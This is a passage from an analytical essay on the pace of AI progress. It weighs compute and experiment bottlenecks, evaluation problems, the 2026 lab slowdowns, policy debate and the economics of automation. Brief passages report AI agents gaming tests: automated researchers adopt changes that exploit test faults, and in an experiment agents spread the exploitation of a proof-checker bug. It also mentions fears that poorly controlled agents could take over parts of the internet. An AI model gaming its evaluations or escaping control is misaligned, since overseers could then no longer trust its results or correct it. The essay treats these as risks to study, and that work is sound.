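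Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only up to the scale of the available computing power. In that case, even a tenfold better algorithm might bring no further gain if the supply of chips is fixed. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because their laboratories kept buying chips, and might look for other kinds if the supply were fixed.

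Some omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements to a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use software tools. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. If one outstanding scientist can solve a problem that a thousand mediocre ones can't, greater intelligence would strengthen the loop more than these estimates imply.

### A shortage of experiments

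A laboratory that suddenly had a million AI researchers might lack the computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) asked whether researchers could make up for this shortage, for example by designing experiments more carefully. They compared spending on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company for one year.

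From these data they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch between labour and computing power as prices change. A value of 2 means that if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company uses 2 per cent more computing power per employee. If the value is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and an explosion remains possible. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

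Two versions of the model gave opposite results. The elasticity was 2.58 when the input was computing power, and −0.10 when the input was the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing power falls tenfold but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Judged by the falling price of computing power, this suggests that computing was probably replacing something else, whereas judged by the rising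 price of a full-size experiment, it suggests that the companies probably couldn't manage without it.

Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But a one-time gain doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but think there is too little evidence to settle the question.

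Better algorithms don't automatically help either. They reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, but they also let the laboratory train a more capable model with the same chips, so an experiment at the new frontier still takes the same share of the laboratory's computing power.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

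AI could also relieve the shortage by earning money to buy more chips. A 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek includes this economic feedback loop and hardware research. Chan and colleagues report that, in the model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The model identifies the conditions for an explosion but doesn't show that they hold, and companies cannot expand their supply of chips as quickly as they can install new software.

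### When research gets harder

Computer chips show how much harder research can become. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They found similar trends in agriculture and drug development.

Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are far easier to multiply than human ones. A laboratory could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours if it interrupted other work, or within weeks if it installed more chips. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase would take about 15 months. They therefore expect rising difficulty to slow progress only slightly, unless AI stops improving before it becomes useful in research.

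Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers with expert-level AI, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens of text they estimate OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI agents produced in one set of tests, on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research and none for its customers.

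A single large increase in the research workforce would not sustain the faster pace, however. Research gets harder as discoveries accumulate, no matter how quickly they come. If AI makes forty years of progress in four, it also meets forty years of rising difficulty in four. The workforce would therefore have to keep growing, and r measures whether improvements in AI would enlarge it quickly enough.

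By this measure, the history of chips is less discouraging than the 18-fold increase in research effort suggests. That increase is just over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 20 times in forty years, or nearly five times for each doubling of effort. The comparison is rough because Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. But it shows that a field can become much harder and still have returns well above 1.

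### What AI contributes to research now

AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. By Anthropic's measure, AI also carried out 26 per cent of the company's research and development autonomously in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1 per cent in March.

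AI's share of the work has risen steeply, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law implies projects would finish only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller, because AI takes time too and may do work nobody would have assigned to a person. It could be larger if AI also helped people with the remaining 74 per cent.

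Cunningham and colleagues collected other measures, which vary widely. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an influential 2025 study that found AI had made programmers less productive, so it is clearer that AI has become more helpful since then than by how much.

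AI is also improving at the decisions that guide research. Anthropic compared the choices of its models with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. On problems with a clear measure to optimise, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. They do much worse at complex debugging, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

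AI's direct improvements to AI have been small so far. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that uses language models to search for better algorithms, found changes that cut language models' training time by 1 per cent. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

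METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, which is more direct evidence of acceleration. AI's contribution to research may explain this, but a company that acquired chips and staff more quickly would also advance faster, so the estimate does not show how much of the change comes from AI improving AI.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

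Cunningham and colleagues tried to separate the loop from these other inputs. They ask when AI would keep accelerating its own progress even if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI need not do all the research for this to happen, and full automation would not guarantee it, because ideas might become harder to find too quickly. The condition is:

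returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, so for an explosion, those 15 points would have to make research about ten times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point.

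Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. The staff would have had to become more than eleven times as productive to reach the threshold. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

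The conclusion depends on which figures are used. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for all stages of development together. If the gain were tenfold and research inputs still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But if AI has only doubled productivity, as some workers in METR's survey believe, the effect is just over 4 per cent per point, which is below even the lower threshold.

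Research inputs have probably also grown faster recently, which would reduce the returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though nobody outside the company knows the initial share.

Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this. These studies share some authors. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote Chan's paper, and Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's. Several estimates therefore come from the same small group of researchers and the same limited data.

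AI companies could supply better data. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to assign researchers and computing power to teams at random and compare the results, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. Their answers would help show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent large numbers of AI researchers from speeding up progress.

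### An explosion in some abilities only

AI may become extremely good at improving certain algorithms without speeding up the rest of AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that take 50 days each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as fast. Training still takes 50 and a half days, just over half as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its use of the chip can at most double.

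Even if the loop continues for longer, it could improve AI mainly at tasks whose results software can check quickly, such as designing algorithms, mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in these narrow abilities than in general.

In an explosion of this kind, mathematicians might see a century of progress in a few years while doctors and builders saw little change. Later advances could then transform other fields separately. This would be a series of changes like the one Genewein and colleagues describe, rather than the single sharp break that Yudkowsky expects, and it would not depend on gradual progress.

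The separation might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its score on a test of AI research might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples. AI could then learn quickly in fields where data are scarce, and an acceleration that began in mathematics and programming could spread to most other intellectual work.

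## How physical, economic and political limits shape the pace

Even an AI that improves itself would depend on laboratories, power stations and government permission. These limits could slow or stop progress. They could also delay some fields while others advance, so that progress would come in separate steps rather than smoothly.

### Experiments in the physical world

Genewein and colleagues use the term "embodied bottleneck" for the need to check new ideas against physical reality. An AI might propose a new material within seconds, but somebody still has to make and test it.

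A research cycle might consist of 10 days of thinking and 90 days of laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking instant, the cycle shrinks from 100 days to 90, so research goes only about 11 per cent faster. More intelligence brings no further gain unless it also changes the laboratory work.

Genewein and colleagues expect more capable AI to need fewer experiments because it will form better hypotheses, and good simulations could replace some of the remaining experiments. The table shows how much this could matter in three kinds of research, each with a 100-day cycle.

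| Thinking and laboratory work | Speed-up with instant thinking | If half the experiments are enough | If a tenth are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days and 90 days | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| 50 days and 50 days | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| 90 days and 10 days | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |

A chemist who makes 200 compounds to find one that works could save a lot of time with an AI that picks the best 20 to make. AI saves much less time when a single experiment can't be shortened below some minimum. To learn whether a drug prevents strokes over five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years, however well they chose the drug.

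Simulation has limits too. If the errors in a weather simulation double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends the useful forecast by less than a week. Engineers can simulate a bridge far more reliably, because small errors in measuring one stay small.

The embodied bottleneck would therefore slow most sciences without stopping them. Because it would slow some much more than others, even a sudden advance in AI could transform them at different times. The bottleneck would also slow AI's self-improvement, since companies have to build and test new chips. If AI can form new concepts only by experimenting on the world, as the abstraction barrier might require, intelligence could grow no faster than experimental science. Anthropic has made a similar point about AI research, citing Amdahl's law and warning that unknown bottlenecks could slow progress, according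 to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

### Money, electricity and chips

Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. If companies around the world spent 500 billion dollars on it this year and kept to that trend, they would spend almost 49 trillion in five years, nearly half of today's world output. Investment growth must therefore slow before then, unless AI makes the whole economy grow explosively.

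A single company would come under financial strain sooner. If it spent 30 billion dollars on computing in one year and followed the trend, it would need 75 billion the next year and nearly 190 billion the year after. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest sum in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would cover little more than the second year's computing.

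Electricity use would also rise steeply. If chips become more energy-efficient as fast as they become cheaper, the power they need grows in line with spending. A developer whose data centre uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need almost 100 gigawatts after five years. Some companies have proposed data centres in orbit, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the rocket launches could damage the ozone layer and that satellite collisions could set off further collisions.

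Buying more chips does not always bring a proportionate gain, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If a job takes 60 hours of calculation and 40 hours of moving data, chips that calculate twice as fast still need 70 hours to finish it. To halve the total time, manufacturers would have to improve the connections as well as the chips.

Genewein and colleagues think recent growth in effective compute might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would give developers about a thousand times as much as they have today. They point to current investment in power generation and gigawatt-scale data centres. But they consider it equally possible that the present method of building AI will reach its limits by then.

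If AI earns less than investors expect, spending on it could stop growing even if the technology keeps improving. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that laboratories might profit from going slower, since each new model costs more than the last and investors would more easily see how the companies could make money. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports his view.

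Flat investment would slow progress but not stop it, since effective compute could still grow up to 4.5-fold a year. Long construction times could also make growth uneven. A developer that waits three years for a power station, then opens a data centre ten times the size of its old one, gets three years of growth at once.

### Knowing what counts as better

Developers improve a system by trying many changes and keeping those that raise its score. The evaluation problem makes this harder above human level, because no reliable score for general ability exists. Genewein and colleagues define ASI by comparison with a group of experts. Testing a system directly against that group would take ten years, which is too long for any developer to wait to compare two versions.

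A faulty test does more harm as real improvements become rarer. Suppose an automated researcher tries 1,000 changes to a model. Ten make the model better, and 30 raise its score only by exploiting a fault in the test. The researcher adopts all 40, so three quarters of the adopted changes are worthless. If real improvements become a tenth as common and the fault stays as easy to exploit, 30 of every 31 adopted changes are worthless. Extra computing power would mostly add more worthless changes. Genewein and colleagues think the agent incidents of 2026 demonstrate this danger in practice.

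AI could write new tests as quickly as models outgrow the old ones, but nobody knows how to choose a limited set of tests that covers general ability. Developers could instead judge AI by its contribution to science. The results would be hard to fake but would arrive rarely, so a developer might wait years to learn which of two versions was better at science.

AI might also help to police the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and co-authors in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking software, and exploiting it quickly spread among the agents. Some of the others pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Paglieri and co-authors think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it. In real use, AI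 referees would also have to resist persuasion by the agents they watch.

The lack of a reliable test for general judgement could produce a long delay in AI progress followed by a jump. If AI's judgement stalled for this reason and somebody invented a test years later, developers could apply all the computing power they had acquired in the meantime, and the neglected abilities might catch up quickly.

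### The laboratories slow themselves down

People can also limit progress on purpose. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in capability. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories stated in a signed letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026).

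The signatories asked for an option to slow down, and people disagreed about whether anyone needed to use it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations of how fast AI will advance if nobody intervenes. Someone who expects change to take decades sees little reason to make sacrifices for extra time.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it made its research systems more secure and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic then announced a temporary slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad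 hoc decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for a wider slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that a group of agents more capable than those in the worst of that summer's incidents, and just as poorly controlled, could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months.

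Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time well. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he has in mind: safer operations, alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and better tests.

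He proposed three steps: companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* adds that Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

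OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company could not tell whether other laboratories were following similar standards. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

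These pauses are too short for the field to advance much. At tenfold yearly growth, effective compute rises by about 30 per cent in six weeks. At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rises by less than two points. Anthropic also continues its smaller experiments, so it will lose less than six weeks of progress.

### Rules for thresholds and speed

The 30 November proposals would have larger effects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and limit the pace of the most capable models.

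One of his rules would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The wait would lengthen each cycle of self-improvement. In the earlier example of three-month generations, software efficiency rose almost 33,000-fold in a year. With a 90-day wait after each generation, only two would fit into the year, and efficiency would rise eightfold.

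Human researchers and older models would still make progress during the three-month wait. But evaluators would have that time to study each generation before it helped create the next, so continuous acceleration would become a series of separate steps. Amodei compares a related rule, a 14-day ban on using a newly trained model for research into stronger AI, to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

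OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold and, at the first, that people could still monitor what the models were doing.

OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity is another way to express a language model's loss. A model with an average loss of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8 (2^3), meaning it is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity could therefore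 fail to reflect the gains behind much of the recent progress.

OpenAI also does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would give public agencies or licensed testers the power to block a model. A joint slowdown without a law is also risky because courts might treat an agreement among competitors to produce less as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

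### The response in Washington

The American government mostly opposed a slowdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected it for fear that China would catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) also reports that David Sacks, who designed the administration's hands-off policy, told the laboratories to slow down if they wanted to and not to pretend that they needed anyone's permission.

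Competition makes voluntary restraint difficult. Homeland Security News Wire notes that biologists restrained their own work on DNA after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, but argues that commercial rivals rarely do the same. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

The White House took some smaller steps. It reached a voluntary accord with leading companies in September that supported outside checks, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the November elections, Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, suggested that the issue could reach a decisive point in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects heavy regulation to face a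 presidential veto and recommends lighter rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

Some opponents of a slowdown suspect the laboratories' motives. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public and most people are wary of the industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposes a slowdown, though his company would sell fewer chips if laboratories trained fewer models.

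Genewein and colleagues think that one visible disaster, or even a credible near miss, might make further scaling politically impossible while it remained technically feasible. This political limit could come closer than any other to stopping progress, but only where governments enforce it. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and states that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose influence to those that adopt it.

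### Could a pause end in a jump?

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would make AI progress more abrupt. If a government bans the training of stronger models but companies keep buying chips, developers can use all the accumulated chips at once when the ban ends. This is a version of the overhang argument in which the trigger is a change in the law rather than a new invention.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the ban. The table assumes a two-year ban and the usual growth rates for hardware, investment and algorithms.

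| What continues for two years | Increase in effective compute | Equivalent at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips, rising investment and better algorithms | 127-fold | 2 years |
| Better chips and better algorithms | 20-fold | 1 year and 3 months |
| Better chips and rising investment | 14-fold | 1 year and 1 month |
| Better chips only | 2.3-fold | 4 months |

Even in the first row, developers only catch up with where they would have been without the ban. The harm comes from skipping the intermediate models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition is better because people and institutions can gain experience with each system and adjust their rules. After a sudden two-year advance, they would have to learn those lessons from a much more powerful model.

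The scenario in the first row is also the least likely. Investors pay for chips largely because they expect better models, so a long ban would probably reduce orders. Huang's business interest in the dispute also suggests that it would. A ban that also slowed research into algorithms would leave an even smaller surplus. But a ban on large training runs alone would let laboratories collect improvements in small experiments and apply them together when the ban ended.

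Lawmakers could also lift a ban gradually. If developers were allowed to triple their effective training compute every four months, a 127-fold increase would take five steps and at least 16 months, with time to test the models from each step before the next. This would work only if governments could measure training runs and resist pressure to release the surplus compute all at once. If the laboratories had spent the pause on alignment and monitoring, as Amodei intends, they would also be better prepared for a jump than if they had built the same model two years earlier.

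If a slowdown applied only to products, capability might grow smoothly inside the laboratories while the public saw no change for a year and then received a year's progress in a single release. Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

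## How capability turns into social change

Economists have a fairly simple account of how a gain in capability changes people's lives. Most work consists of many tasks, AI takes over some before others, and the tasks it can't yet do limit overall output. Genewein and colleagues offer no developed theory of their own.

### The tasks that remain

Suppose a company's product takes 100 hours of labour, ten hours on each of ten tasks. If AI does six of the tasks instantly and at no cost, the product takes only 40 hours, so the same staff can make 2.5 times as many. In general:

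output per worker = original output per worker ÷ (1 − share of labour automated)

This is Amdahl's law for the case in which the automated part takes no time at all.

| Share of labour automated | Output per worker | Gain from the last ten percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 14% |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 25% |
| 80% | 5 times | 50% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100% |

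If AI takes over one of the ten tasks each year, output per worker grows by 11 per cent in the first year and doubles in the ninth. Steady automation therefore produces its sharpest change near the end. Once AI does all ten tasks, the formula has no finite value, and materials, energy or demand, rather than labour, limits output. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), published by Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, also predicts that society will change "slowly at first but then suddenly".

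The example assumes that workers move to the tasks that remain. If ten specialists each do one task and AI takes over six of the tasks, six people have nothing to do. If none of them can do another job in the company, the company produces as much as before with four employees. If three can retrain, seven people share the four remaining tasks and output rises 1.75-fold. The same advance in AI can therefore cause layoffs in one company and rapid growth in another.

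It also assumes that no task can replace another. When one can, the large gains come earlier. Suppose the last task left to automate is a visit from an engineer. If customers accept free automated help by video instead, the company gets the full gain before any robot can make the visit, and such a robot would add little.

AI also costs money. If it does each task for a tenth of the cost of labour, automating 60 per cent of the work lets the company make 2.2 times as much for the same money. Automating 80 per cent raises this to 3.6 times, 90 per cent to 5.3 times, and full automation to ten times at most. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. If AI takes on a tenth of the remaining labour each year, output per worker grows by a steady 11 per cent a year.

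Whether an economy goes through one upheaval or several depends largely on which tasks are automated last in each industry. Builders might be waiting for dexterous robots, drug companies for faster trials, and accountants for a law that lets software sign an audit. Their final, largest gains would then come years apart. But if most industries need the same ability, such as sound judgement over a long project, a single advance could complete automation in all of them at about the same time.

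Restrepo (2025) studies the end of this process, when computers can do all economically valuable work. AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, which he calls bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest, which he calls supplementary work. Growth then comes from adding computing power, and wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. If 2 dollars of computing can replace an hour of an accountant's work, her hourly wage approaches 2 dollars. Labour's share of national income approaches zero. Restrepo describes where the economy ends up, so his result is compatible with either a sudden or a gradual path.

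### Competence and coordination

The task example ignores how well people work together. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) makes this central and defines levels of AI by their effects on the economy. The DeepMind Institute published the essay on 29 October. The institute's essays do not represent Google's official view, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

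The accompanying technical paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), gives each person or AI system two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as programming. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can usefully become. As a human firm grows, its staff can divide the work more finely, but they also spend more time in meetings, lose information when they pass work on, and pursue their own interests. In the paper's numerical example, output per worker is highest at this size:

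best size of firm = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers at a coordination score of 0.75, between 16 and 17 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. Above a score of 1, larger firms always produce more per worker. As in the task example, equal steps in ability have larger and larger effects. Imas and his co-authors admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, so the numbers are illustrations of the mechanism, not predictions about real firms.

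Their imaginary economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Because a firm needs both skills, a coder working alone has an overall competence of only 1.8, while a coder and a writer together reach 5. A team of people can therefore outperform an AI that is better than the average person. The table shows what happens to the fourteen workers when firms can also rent copies of an AI.

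| Level of AI | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least average human competence and coordination, but not better than the best human at every task | Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46% |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than every human at every task, with coordination of at most 1 | AI firms stay at about seven copies, and coordinators earn more than specialists |
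| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best human at every task | One giant AI firm supplies the largest market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| ASI | Better than every human at every task and at coordination, which is above 1 | A giant AI firm again, with specialists still working in a small market and no coordinators |

These definitions differ from those in the June paper, although Legg co-authored both. Minimal AGI is measured against the average person instead of the median, and ASI has to surpass individuals instead of a well-coordinated group of thousands of experts. The last row describes only an AI that has just reached ASI, so it doesn't show whether specialists would keep their jobs for long.

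Imas and colleagues then let AI improve continuously along two paths. In one, coordination stays at 0.96 while task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. People and AI work in the same firm, which gradually cuts its specialists from the equivalent of 4.6 full-time workers to none as AI replaces them. In the other, task skills stay at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. People and AI work in separate firms, and all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms can undercut human ones and all twelve lose their jobs.

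As in the bookkeeping example, smooth progress on the second path causes an abrupt loss of jobs, here without AI improving at any individual task. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this in advance because they test one system at a time. But the model compares economies after firms have finished adjusting, so it does not show whether the jobs would disappear over a month or twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adapt slowly is weaker here, because a new AI-only firm has no old organisation to change. It would still need customers, licences and suppliers, however. Imas and his co-authors also acknowledge that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm.

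Current AI appears to be well below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord which imply that ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. They add that the estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. In a note on the essay, Imas predicts that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

### What happened with electricity

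In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David gave figures for Narayanan's example, the slow electrification of factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920. Factory productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

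Owners had good reason to wait, because their steam engines still worked and scrapping them early would have wasted money. The full gains also required a new layout, so they came most easily in new factories. After the delay, productivity therefore rose fairly suddenly, much as output in the task example surges after years of modest gains.

Companies that use AI need far less new equipment, and the supplier can improve the product for every customer overnight. Prices also fall quickly, which drives cognitive industrialization. Inc. Russia, citing data from Ramp, an American business payments company, reports that the average price of processing a million tokens fell by 21 per cent in one month in autumn 2026.

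Reorganisation still takes time. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in its training programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 per cent used AI, up from 56 per cent two years earlier, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations. Most of these businesses are like a factory that has bought electric motors but kept its old layout. Owners who join a training programme are probably keener than most, so the gap between using AI and fully integrating it may be larger among other small businesses.

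### How many firms use AI

The most representative figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until late 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2023, between 3 and 5 per cent had, depending on firm size, and by September 2025 between 7 and 13 per cent had. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the overall rate grew by 68 per cent in the last year of that series.

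In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began to ask firms about AI use in any business function. The broader question raised the figures immediately and made them impossible to compare with earlier ones. On this measure, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that use rose from 17.3 per cent of firms in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI in about three years. Firms have adopted AI at least as fast as they expected to. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to early May, found that between 20 and 23 per cent expected to use it within six months.

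The rise in AI use has not been smooth. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that in late 2025 the share of employees at firms using AI had slipped by a percentage point to 11 per cent, with a sharper fall at the largest firms. Several other surveys also showed use levelling off. Within a year, use had risen past its earlier level.

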